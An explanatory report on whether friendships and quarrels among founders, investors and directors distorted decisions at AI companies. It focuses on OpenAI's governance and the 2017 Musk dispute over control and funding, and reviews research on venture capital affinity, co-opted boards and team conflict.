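# Personal relationships and founder-investor conflict in decisions at AI companies: what the evidence shows

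## What would it mean for a personal tie or quarrel to distort a decision at an AI company?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are young, and a few people at each decide who invests, what legal form the company takes, who sits on its board and when it releases a new system. Many of those people knew each other before they became colleagues. Some were friends, housemates, relatives or couples, and several have since fallen out in public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the easiest company in which to study whether these ties and quarrels changed decisions, because lawsuits have made its founders' private notes, messages and sworn testimony public.

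When a board of only a few people controls a very large company, one friendship or grudge can settle a close vote. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors on the board at the top of the organisation. AP put the company's value at $852 billion in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a possible stock market listing in June 2026, according to ABC News in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

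### Who controls what

Founders usually write the company's mission, hire the first staff and keep a senior post. They therefore control the daily work and much of what everyone else learns about it.

A backer is anyone who funds the company, whether an investor who wants a return or a donor to a nonprofit. Investors bargain for rights in exchange for their money. When Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it obtained a claim on profits of up to $20 billion, became the exclusive cloud supplier and received a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one model. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the January ruling that sent Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI towards trial, describes those terms. Musk, as a donor, gave up his money. He donated about $38 million, much of it through donor-advised funds (accounts that pass gifts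 on to charities), and had notice that he would lose control of the assets once he paid them in. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, that a donor who dislikes what a charity does next can generally only stop giving. But Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case, held that California law let him sue over the purpose of his gifts.

Board directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest transactions. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn a profit but may not distribute it to owners, and its directors serve a stated purpose, which at OpenAI is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a better-than-human form of AI) benefits all of humanity. Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative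 of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Without shareholders, a nonprofit board is freer to put its purpose ahead of money, but fewer outsiders have both the power and a regular reason to object when directors favour a friend.

OpenAI has combined the two kinds of board, and the mix has changed over time. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit stayed in control but moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. On 28 October 2025 the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission. The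 nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and held 26 per cent of the Group at that point. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. Anthropic, a rival lab, is also a public benefit corporation, but Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would be unique in keeping a nonprofit's board in control of one.

The Foundation has considerable power on paper. It alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them. Those directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But all the Foundation's directors except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also joined the Group's board, though a second was due to leave it within a year and serve only on the Foundation's. Not For Private Gain, a campaign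 that had opposed the original plan, warned in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that if these directors end up loyal mainly to the company, the power to fire them means very little, since they would have to fire themselves. A critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

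The same people recur throughout the record, and most of them gave evidence when Musk's lawsuit came to trial in spring 2026:

- Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. The board dismissed him in 2023 and he returned within days.
- Elon Musk, co-founder, donor and first co-chair with Altman, left the board in February 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, is OpenAI's president.
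- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder, was its chief scientist.
- Mira Murati was its chief technology officer.
- Shivon Zilis, a director until March 2023, has worked for Musk and has children with him.
- Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were directors who took part in dismissing Altman and lost their seats when he came back.
- Reid Hoffman was a director from March 2018 to March 2023 while also on Microsoft's board.
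- Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer.

### What counts as distortion

A personal tie or quarrel distorts a decision if the same people, with the same information, would have decided differently without it. A personal tie is friendship, kinship, marriage, romance, shared housing or long personal loyalty between people who make or influence a decision.

Distortion by a personal tie or quarrel is a narrower idea than bad judgement. Board members with no personal ties can still make a terrible decision, and a grudge can lead a founder to a wise one. Strong feeling is not enough to show distortion either. If a director loathes the chief executive and votes to dismiss him, but would have dismissed anyone with the same record, the loathing did not change the vote.

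The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence on professional judgement. The risk exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. A director who votes on a contract with her brother's firm has a conflict of interest as soon as the contract reaches the board, but her vote is distorted only if she would have voted differently on the same contract with a stranger's firm. The chapter counts favours to friends and family, as well as money, among the interests that can create a conflict. It explains that policies focus on money because money is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more. Rules with that focus are likely to miss more conflicts that come from friendships than from shareholdings.

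Ordinary financial motive also falls outside the definition, and in real cases the two arrive together. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version, Brockman wrote in his private notes of a chance "to get out from Elon". A few lines later he asked himself: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" If the money alone would have led him to the same choice, his wish to be free of Musk distorted nothing, however sincere it was. (OpenAI's answer to Musk's use of these notes is that nobody promised him a permanent nonprofit, that he knew of the for-profit plans, and that he sued because he could not have control.)

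A quarrel can also accompany a real disagreement without causing it. Relationship conflict is friction over personality, trust or dislike, while task conflict is disagreement over the work itself, such as strategy, safety or money. Two founders who disagree about safety for a year will probably end up disliking each other, and a later observer may mistake the dislike for the cause of the disagreement. The two kinds of conflict are harder than usual to separate at AI companies, because the character of the person in charge is arguably part of the work. Altman testified that OpenAI began partly from the view that no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Musk told the same jury that an untrustworthy person in charge of AI would be a danger to the whole world, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). Either statement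 could express a principle or justify a personal dislike, and the speaker may not know which.

A tie or quarrel can distort a decision by at least four routes. The examples are invented.

- Favouring a friend: a chief executive buys computing power from a former housemate's start-up although another supplier offers the same service for less.
- Punishing an enemy: a founder turns down a useful safety partnership because the other lab's head once fired her.
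- Withholding or leaking information: a director tells his wife, who runs a competitor, what the board plans to release next spring.
- Choosing colleagues by loyalty: a chief executive gives a board seat to an old friend over a better candidate, because the friend will never vote against him.

The definition holds information constant, which matters when a personal tie affects what directors know. If a director hides a failed safety test to protect a friend, the other directors may then vote as anyone would on the facts they have. The distorted decision is the director's choice to hide the test, and the board's vote is a consequence of it. Similarly, when a chief executive picks a loyal director, the distorted decision is the appointment, and its effects appear years later in votes that look regular.

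Under the same condition, the benefits of friendship don't count as distortion. A founder who has watched a friend work for ten years knows things about him that no interview would reveal, and if she hires him because of that knowledge, a stranger who knew as much would have hired him too. Trust also helps bad news reach people who can act on it, since people seldom take their worries to a colleague they distrust. Toner testified that one starting point for Altman's dismissal was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns to her, as The Journal reported in *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. A company that banned all personal ties would lose these advantages along with the favouritism, and would not obviously make better decisions.

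### How much the evidence is worth

We can't observe how a board would have decided without its members' friendships, so any claim that they distorted a particular decision has to rest on what people wrote and said. The strongest evidence is a court finding on the exact point at issue, followed in order by documents from the time, sworn testimony, journalism that relies on unnamed sources, and the parties' own publicity.

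Court findings come first because a judge or jury has heard both sides, but they settle only the question the court answered. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. That finding leaves open whether anyone deceived Musk, and why. Much of the text in a court's order is not a finding. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) recites Musk's claim that the directors were aligned with Altman and Brockman, but labels it an allegation; OpenAI describes all its directors except Altman as independent. The background in the January 2026 ruling is mostly undisputed, but the law required the judge at that stage to draw every justified inference in Musk's favour.

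A document written at the time is usually the best available evidence of what someone wanted. The English judge Leggatt (2013), in *Evidence based on recollection*, part of a ruling in a commercial case, advised courts to place little if any reliance on what witnesses remember of meetings and conversations. He wrote that people revise their memories of past beliefs to fit their present ones, and that a lawsuit makes this worse because witnesses have loyalties and spend months rereading papers that argue one side. His advice applies directly to claims that a personal tie or quarrel distorted a decision, because these are nearly always disputes about a past state of mind. Popplewell, another English judge, accepts most of this in his lecture *Judging Truth from Memory* but thinks courts may now undervalue recollection. Even notes written the same evening can be wrong, because people who go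 into a meeting hoping for agreement tend to hear it, and loyalty can affect a memory as it forms. A private diary is therefore good evidence of what its writer felt but weaker evidence of what the other person said.

Sworn testimony ranks below documents for the reasons Leggatt gives, but only testimony lets a lawyer ask a witness what a note meant and test the answer.

Much of what the public knows about these companies comes from journalism, some of it very good, but readers cannot question an unnamed source. When xAI relied on three news articles to show that OpenAI had told investors not to fund competitors, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called newspaper articles "classic hearsay" and gave them little weight. Altman denied the claim under oath and said that certain investors would lose access to confidential information if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. The judge took no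 position on who was right. Retelling also introduces small errors. Roytburg's article presents Brockman's remark about "making the billions" and his fear of "a very nasty fight" as if he wrote both under one heading, but the ruling on FindLaw quotes them from separate exhibits, days apart.

Press releases, social media posts, and summaries of investigations that a company commissioned into itself come last as evidence. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers kept examples of all three from the jury, including the announced results of a law firm's inquiry into Altman's dismissal. She did so because nobody could cross-examine the statements, so their exclusion doesn't show that they are false. A press release is decent evidence of what a company promised and when, but poor evidence of the company's reasons.

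In the same order, the judge ruled sensibly on questions about private life. She barred questions about one personal allegation against Musk because the defendants could point to no other evidence for it. She allowed questions about his relationship with Zilis, despite his objection that it was irrelevant and prejudicial, because it bore on Zilis's credibility and her role as a conduit between him and OpenAI.

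## What does research on other companies say about friendship, quarrels and judgement?

Researchers can't rerun a board's vote without the friendships, but they can use data on thousands of companies to compare people who share a tie with similar people who don't. Almost none of this work concerns AI companies. Most of it measures affinity, meaning similarities unrelated to ability, such as a shared school, employer or ethnic background. Affinity is much easier to look up than friendship, but two people who went to the same college may be close friends or complete strangers.

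### Investors who choose each other

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, often jointly with an investor from another firm. The one who starts the deal usually picks the co-investor, and both tend to join the company's board, where they make decisions together. Years later, it is fairly clear how the investment turned out.

Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2012), in *The Cost of Friendship*, collected the biographies of 3,510 venture capitalists who had invested in 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. They looked up each person's schools and past employers, and inferred ethnicity mainly from surnames. To find whom each lead investor could have picked as a co-investor but didn't, they listed, for every real pair, people at other firms who had invested in the same industry within 30 days of the deal and had never invested alongside the lead investor. From the roughly two million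 hypothetical pairs this produced, they drew 50,000 to compare with 17,473 real pairs working together for the first time.

Investors strongly favoured people like themselves. Two investors were 20.5 per cent more likely to team up if they had attended the same university, and 42.5 per cent more likely if they had both been undergraduates there. Belonging to the same ethnic minority raised the chance by 22.8 per cent, and having worked for the same employer raised it by 64 per cent. Ability seemed to count for less, as two people with degrees from top universities were only 8.5 per cent more likely to work together. The preferences remained when the researchers compared each real partner with an imaginary one from the same firm, so lead investors weren't simply seeking a particular firm's expertise.

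Pairs of investors with more in common did worse. Gompers and colleagues counted an investment as a success only if the company reached an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock market. About 21 per cent of the pairs' investments did. Success was 18 per cent less likely if the two investors had once worked for the same employer, 22 per cent less likely if they had attended the same undergraduate college, and 25 per cent less likely if they belonged to the same ethnic minority. These are relative falls, so a 25 per cent fall lowers the chance of success from 21 per cent to about 16. Ethnicity had no effect on an investor's individual record, and a pair with one minority investor did no worse than others, so the lower success of pairs from the same minority came from the pairing itself.

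Investors who had attended the same business school did no worse together than other investors did. Because business school classmates often know each other well, this is some evidence against the idea that old friends make poor partners.

Similar investors might do worse because they accept weaker companies for the pleasure of working together. Or they might choose equally good companies but oversee them badly, because neither likes to contradict the other about a failing chief executive or a poor strategy. To separate these explanations, Gompers and colleagues controlled for facts that investors could see at the time of the deal: whether the founder had started a venture-backed company before, how mature the company was, which funding round it had reached and how much press coverage it had. If similar investors did worse only because they chose worse companies, the penalty should mostly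 disappear among companies that looked equally good. It shrank by only 17 per cent, and the researchers attribute the other 83 per cent to what the investors did after the deal. They also found that the penalty was greatest among the companies that had looked most promising, which is hard to explain by bad choices at the start.

The researchers also worried that a company's quality might determine who invests in it. A founder with a weak company, for example, can't insist on a varied group of backers. So they used the similarity between the two firms' other employees, who had no part in the deal, as a stand-in for the similarity of each pair. Firms tend to hire people who resemble their existing partners, so the stand-in predicts how alike the pair will be, but the quality of one company shouldn't affect it. The penalty appeared in this test too.

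The 83 per cent figure is still less reliable than it appears. The estimate counts everything that a few observable facts about the company don't capture as bad oversight. Investors know far more about a start-up than what appears in the press. If friends excused a founder's unreliability when they chose the company, much of that mistake would show up in the data as poor decisions later. The stand-in reduces this problem, though firms with similar staff may also share other traits that affect their results. Nobody observed the decisions themselves, which Gompers and colleagues say are hard to document, let alone measure.

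*The cost of friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016), the published journal version, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the harm was greatest in early-stage investments. The estimated sizes of the effects have varied, however. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported later figures from Gompers and Silpa Kovvali, which count both acquisitions and IPOs as successes. The success rate was 11.5 per cent lower for investors who shared a school background and 26.4 to 32.2 per cent lower for those who shared an ethnicity. The ethnicity effect is a little larger than in 2012 and the school effect is about half the size, although the 2012 school figure covered only undergraduate colleges.

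None of these estimates can show whether a relationship affected the outcome in a particular case. The 2012 figures imply that about 16 of every hundred investments by pairs from the same college would succeed, instead of 21, but the data can't show which investments account for that net difference.

### When a tie helps

Ties between an investor and a founder seem to work differently. Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing*, studied American deals from 2000 to 2020. In a third of them, a founder had attended the same university as a partner at the investment firm. A shared university made an investor about 10 per cent more likely to choose a start-up and made the investment 18 per cent larger on average. These companies were also 2.6 percentage points more likely to reach an IPO than others in the same investor's portfolio, which is a large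 gain given that only about 6 per cent of the start-ups in the sample did so.

To test whether the tie itself mattered, the researchers looked at investment firms that had lost a partner. The chance that a firm would back start-ups from that partner's university fell by 2.8 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average. It fell even when the partner had died, retired or left the industry, so the result doesn't depend on partners taking their contacts to a rival.

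The start-ups did just as well if the partner with the tie left after the investment. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that university ties help investors to choose, because investors learn things about these founders that they wouldn't learn about strangers. This is consistent with the ties having most influence when founders came from less prestigious universities, since outsiders had less to judge them by. Such information improves investors' judgement rather than distorting it, but not all founders have equal access to this benefit. Founders from universities that favour the children of former students in admissions were more than twice as likely to share a university with their investor.

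The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. An investor who knows a founder has better information about him, whereas two investors who know each other learn nothing extra about the company and may find it harder to disagree. If that is right, the most worrying ties are those between people who are supposed to check each other.

Studies disagree about whether shared ethnicity between investors and founders helps or harms an investment. Deepak Hegde and Justin Tumlinson studied 22,000 venture capital partners and 85,000 start-up executives from 1991 to 2010 and found that investors preferred executives of their own ethnicity, particularly when the start-up looked unlikely to succeed. These start-ups later had more IPOs and higher income, even though the preference looks like favouritism. *Researchers find venture capitalists do better investing in start-ups run by entrepreneurs*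 (2014), a summary of their work, credits better communication and coordination after the investment. *Ethnic Matching in the U.S. Venture Capital Market*, by Ola Bengtsson and David Hsu, also reports that investors put more money into founders of their own ethnicity and more often took a role on the board. But it found that these investments turned out worse. Because the two studies disagree on nearly the same question, neither is much use for predicting how such a tie affected one company.

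The study closest to an experiment, *Diversity and Performance in Entrepreneurial Teams* (Calder-Wang, Gompers and Huang, 2024), followed more than 3,000 Harvard Business School students who built start-ups in teams of five to seven for a required course. In the class of 2013, a computer assigned students to teams at random. The next three classes chose their own teammates and, like the venture capitalists, favoured people of their own ethnicity, school and past employer. Outside judges ranked the results.

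Among the randomly assigned teams, an increase of one standard deviation in ethnic diversity (a typical difference between teams) lowered a team's ranking by about 9 percentile points. This conflicts with the venture capital result, even though Gompers worked on both studies. When students chose their own teams, the effect was about 60 per cent smaller. Calder-Wang and colleagues suggest that people who choose each other across ethnic lines often share something else that researchers can't easily see, such as a career interest. A semester of coursework is a poor model of ten years running a company, but random assignment ensures that the results don't depend on who chose whom, which no study of real investors can do completely.

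### Directors and the chief executive

Unlike investors in a joint deal, who are roughly equals, a board has authority over the chief executive, and a tie between them could weaken that authority. Hwang and Kim (2009) examined this in *It pays to have friends*. At the time, the usual definition of an independent director excluded people with financial or family ties to the chief executive or the company, but ignored friendship and other social ties. By that definition, 87 per cent of the boards in their data were independent. When they also excluded people with social ties, the share fell to 62 per cent, so more than a quarter of the boards that passed the usual test failed the stricter one.

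Boards whose directors also had no social ties to the chief executive awarded significantly lower pay and linked it more closely to the company's results. The chief executive's job also depended more on those results. Finance researchers call this turnover-performance sensitivity, meaning how much more likely a chief executive is to lose the job when the company does badly.

A weak link between bad results and dismissal could mean that directors are protecting a friend, or that they know from long acquaintance that the chief executive is good and has had an unlucky year. *Does the Rolodex Matter?* takes up the second explanation. It covers chief executives who belong to the same social networks as some of their directors, a looser tie than friendship that includes people linked only through others. These chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, even after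 adjustments for their ability and for the better information that connected directors might have. Only 62 per cent of all dismissed chief executives found new employment, but the well-connected ones were more likely to find a new and better post.

A director may also feel loyal to a chief executive without any earlier tie, simply because the chief executive helped to appoint them. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured this with a simple fraction:

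Co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

The score ranges from 0, if every director joined the board before the chief executive took office, to 1, if none did. The average was 0.47 in the sample of large, medium and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010.

An increase of one standard deviation in co-option weakened the link between poor results and the chief executive's dismissal by about two-thirds. As co-option rose, chief executives were also paid more, without their pay becoming correspondingly more dependent on results. Companies spent more on buildings and equipment, which may mean that chief executives were free to expand for the sake of size. The share of independent directors, the conventional measure, explained little of this. Independent directors who had joined under the sitting chief executive behaved much like insiders.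 Supervision was closer where more independent directors had joined before the chief executive took office, but these directors made up only 35 per cent of the board on average.

Long-serving chief executives usually have more directors who arrived after them, and may have kept their jobs because they are good at them. Coles and colleagues therefore removed the part of co-option that length of service explains, and got similar results. They also used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new ones, who all joined under the sitting chief executive. The rule therefore raised co-option at these companies whatever the chief executive wanted, and the main effects still mostly appeared.

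The weakest part of the study is its measure of dismissal. Companies often present a dismissal as a resignation, so the researchers counted any chief executive who left before 60 as forced out. Someone who left at 55 for a better job would count as dismissed. The study also measures the order in which people arrived, which could matter for reasons other than gratitude or friendship. A chief executive may choose directors who already share his views, and they would support him without any sense of loyalty.

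### Quarrels

Most research on dislike studies work teams. Researchers ask members how much conflict their team has, measure the team's performance, and calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where zero means that performance doesn't tend to rise or fall with conflict, and a negative number means that teams with more conflict tend to perform worse.

Relationship conflict has looked harmful throughout this research, but researchers have disagreed about task conflict, which is disagreement over the work. Many hoped it would help, because people who disagree share more information and are less likely to drift into a bad decision together. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found different correlations between task conflict and performance. Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart pooled 25 samples in 2003 and found a correlation of −0.23.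 In 2012, Frank de Wit and colleagues pooled 95 samples and found almost none (−0.01). Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, pooled 211 samples and found a correlation of −0.09.

Yuan and colleagues also covered process conflict, which is disagreement over who should do what, and status conflict, which is a contest over rank and influence within the team. The table compares their averages with those from 2012. The last column gives the range in which Yuan and colleagues expect the true correlation to fall in 80 per cent of settings.

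| Kind of conflict | Average in 2012 | Average in the update | Samples in the update | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.01 | −0.09 | 211 | −0.48 to 0.30 |
| Relationship | −0.16 | −0.28 | 204 | −0.61 to 0.05 |
| Process | −0.15 | −0.33 | 40 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Status | not covered | −0.38 | 15 | −0.61 to −0.15 |

The correlation of −0.28 between relationship conflict and performance is a real tendency with many exceptions. Its square, about 8 per cent, is the share of the differences in one measure that goes with differences in the other. If conflict and performance both followed the usual bell curve, about 59 per cent of teams with above-average relationship conflict would perform below average and 41 per cent above it. For task conflict the split would be about 53 to 47. Both splits would be closer to even if the researchers had not adjusted the correlations upwards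 to allow for imperfect questionnaires.

The effects of task conflict vary widely, and this variation matters more than the average. In some settings, teams that argue about the work do noticeably better than teams that don't. Task conflict did more harm where it was more closely linked to relationship conflict. One explanation is that people who dislike each other hear an ordinary objection as an attack. Studies that used a newer set of questions about task conflict found that it overlapped much less with relationship conflict and had more favourable results. Some of the apparent harm from disagreement may therefore be harm from dislike, which the older questions also picked up.

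Failure may also cause quarrels. Teams that are doing badly have more to argue about, and members who feel bitter may rate their team poorly. Both task and relationship conflict looked more harmful when members rated their own team's performance than when someone else did. Task conflict also looked more harmful when researchers measured it at the same time as performance than when they measured performance later. These explanations can't fully account for the link between relationship conflict and poor performance, though, because that link grew stronger over time in studies that measured conflict more than once.

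In these studies, both relationship conflict and task conflict were more weakly linked to the quality of a team's decisions than to its general effectiveness. A team whose members strongly dislike each other may still decide fairly well but struggle to carry out the decision.

### What carries over to AI companies

There are too few leading AI companies to repeat any of this research on them. If a tie lowered the chance of success from 21 per cent to 16, roughly the effect that Gompers and colleagues found, a researcher would need about 940 investments with the tie and 940 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standards. The studies can suggest which ties deserve suspicion at an AI company, but showing whether a tie changed a particular decision requires documents and testimony from that company.

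The measures of success don't carry over well either. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will count as a success by the venture capital studies' main measure, but that won't show whether personal loyalties led it away from its charitable purpose or made it careless about safety. The research on boards has a similar limit, because it treats a chief executive's survival after poor financial results as a sign of weak supervision. Share prices don't measure whether a nonprofit board chose well, because its mission comes first and it might be right to dismiss a chief executive whose company is doing well financially, or to keep one whose caution is losing money.

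The concern about who appointed the directors should apply at least as strongly to nonprofits, which have no shareholders to vote out a friendly board. Given Coles and colleagues' findings, it is reasonable to ask how many of the directors whom OpenAI calls independent joined while Altman was chief executive. But their measure, the fraction of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, is less informative about a founder who has been in charge from the start. Almost every director will have joined later, so the fraction will be close to 1 whether or not the board is willing to challenge the founder.

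The sums invested in AI companies are also much larger. The average start-up in Garfinkel and colleagues' data raised $26 million in total, while Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI was worth $1 billion. An investor with that much at stake has good reason to check the company thoroughly, which probably leaves less room for friendship to decide whether to invest. Checking doesn't remove the problem, though, because the harm that Gompers and colleagues describe came mostly after the investment, when the investors were already on the board. They also found that the harm was greatest in early-stage investments. If AI companies follow the same pattern, personal ties had their largest effect when the companies were small and a few founders and donors could settle the important questions among themselves.

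## Did the founders' quarrel with Musk shape how OpenAI was funded and structured?

In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 employees, and its four founders were deciding its future among themselves. By February 2018 they had agreed that it needed a for-profit company but not on who would control that company, and OpenAI had lost Musk, its biggest backer. Much of what the founders wrote to each other is now public, some of it through Musk's lawsuit and some because OpenAI released it in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets, though some passages are still redacted. The founders' calls and meetings are known only from notes and testimony.

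### The cost of computing

OpenAI's research was becoming much more expensive. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors (the chips that train AI systems) within two months. On 12 July he proposed going from 600 processors to 5,000, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Donors could cover that, but he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially and thought the hardware needed to build AGI might cost nearly $10 billion.

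Donations fell short of that level. OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch in 2015. Musk had suggested the figure and told Brockman, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) put the donations it received from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million. In notes from November 2017, Brockman recorded $150 million as the most OpenAI would need for 2018 alone, so five years of donations would not have covered one year at that rate.

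Musk was himself open to a for-profit structure. Before OpenAI launched, he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. On 13 July 2017 Brockman told Zilis, then Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI move to a for-profit in 2018. On 11 August an OpenAI system beat leading players of the video game Dota 2, and that night Musk told the others it was time for OpenAI's next step. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, the judge in Musk's lawsuit later saw evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

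### Who would own the company

The founders quarrelled over ownership and control. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever went to Musk's house near San Francisco to discuss the terms. *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* dates the meeting to August 2017. Musk had given each of them a new Tesla beforehand, and Brockman told the jury this was meant to make them feel "indebted". Sutskever brought Musk a Tesla-themed painting in return.

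In Brockman's account, the mood changed when they proposed equal shares for all the founders. Musk sat quietly for several minutes, said "I decline", and stormed around the table. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*. Musk then took the painting and asked when they would be leaving OpenAI. According to a report reposted by Sarkari Forms, he also said he would withhold funding until they decided what to do.

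Brockman gave this account nearly nine years later, as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit. Musk testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 talks, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The emails are consistent with Musk being angry in August, but not with a final break then. On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a list of Brockman and Sutskever's remaining questions. Seven minutes later Musk replied that it was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company. By 13 September he was telling them that he had "a really good feeling about this".

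Press accounts of the ownership split differ, probably because the founders discussed several.

| Proposal | Musk's share | Brockman's and Sutskever's shares | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, August | Same as the other founders | Same as Musk | Brockman's testimony; Zilis's email of 28 August |
| Zilis's suggestion, 28 August | Not stated | A little over a tenth of Musk's | Her email to Musk |
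| Musk's position, by 4 September | 50–60% | Not stated | A message between Zilis and Brockman |
| Brockman and Sutskever's proposal, autumn | Just over 50% | 11% each | Brockman's testimony |

The 11 per cent figure comes from Local News Matters' report of Brockman's testimony. It would have left about 27 per cent for Altman, the staff and everyone else, and given Brockman and Sutskever roughly twice what Zilis had thought would satisfy them. OpenAI (2024) attributes the message about Musk's 50–60 per cent to Zilis, while the email archive lists it under Brockman's name. Either way, it is second-hand. OpenAI also says Musk told the others that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

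Control of the board mattered more than the shares. In his email of 13 September, Musk proposed to appoint four directors, with three seats for the other founders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, when he would have a quarter of the votes. But he also proposed that new directors would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors could therefore block a newcomer, so Musk, with four, could have kept the board at seven and held his majority indefinitely. He may not have intended this, since he added that if everyone else they invited was against them, "we should probably lose". Two days later, on Musk's instructions, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

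### The emails of 20 September

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On 19 September they were considering a final commitment, but the next day they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts".

The founders told Musk that they badly wanted to work with him and would give up equity or make themselves easy to fire to do it. But his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said he didn't want that, yet he insisted on being chief executive of the new company, though he also said he hated the role. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent "an AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create. They also objected to a plan to buy Cerebras, a chip start-up, through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to earn a return for its shareholders might harm OpenAI's mission.

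They had doubts about Altman too. They wrote to him that they hadn't been able to "fully trust" his judgements during the talks, and that his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing. They also asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and said they didn't understand how AGI connected to his political goals.

They also criticized themselves, writing that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing Musk on control, and that they had held back their concerns for fear of harming the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners. In August they had told Zilis that a guarantee against one person's absolute control was non-negotiable. By September they were, in their own words, ready to sweep the question "under the rug", and they credited Altman with standing his ground. Gompers and colleagues suspected something similar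 of investors who are too friendly to contradict each other. The founders' admission is good evidence that a personal tie led them to hold back an objection for a time, although fear of losing Musk's money must explain some of their silence.

Musk answered nine minutes later. "I will no longer fund OpenAI," he wrote, until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool giving free funding to people who were creating a start-up. Within the hour he added that the earlier terms were no longer on offer. Altman replied the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

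Altman was less cheerful in private. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found some of their messages childish, and wanted ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. Dislike of Musk alone can't explain the argument, since within three days Brockman and Sutskever had questioned Altman as well as Musk, and Altman had questioned them in turn.

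### Tesla and Musk's departure

*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk stopped his regular donations but kept paying until 2020 for an office that OpenAI shared with Neuralink, his brain-implant company. The lost donations mattered because Musk had provided 70 per cent of the cash until then, according to Brockman's note of what Musk said. Other donors partly replaced him. By OpenAI's count, it received less than $45 million from Musk in total and more than $90 million from everyone else, Fortune (2024) reported.

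In early October, by OpenAI's account, Musk set conditions for resuming: two more board seats for him, and promises from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time or recruit away staff. They never agreed. Weeks later he began arguing that OpenAI should merge into Tesla, which he said would immediately give it a $1 billion budget. OpenAI says its staff didn't want to work at Tesla. In Brockman's notes of 6 November, Sutskever worries about being "locked into" Tesla's strategy, while Altman can imagine a workable arrangement, depending on how much OpenAI came to rely on it.

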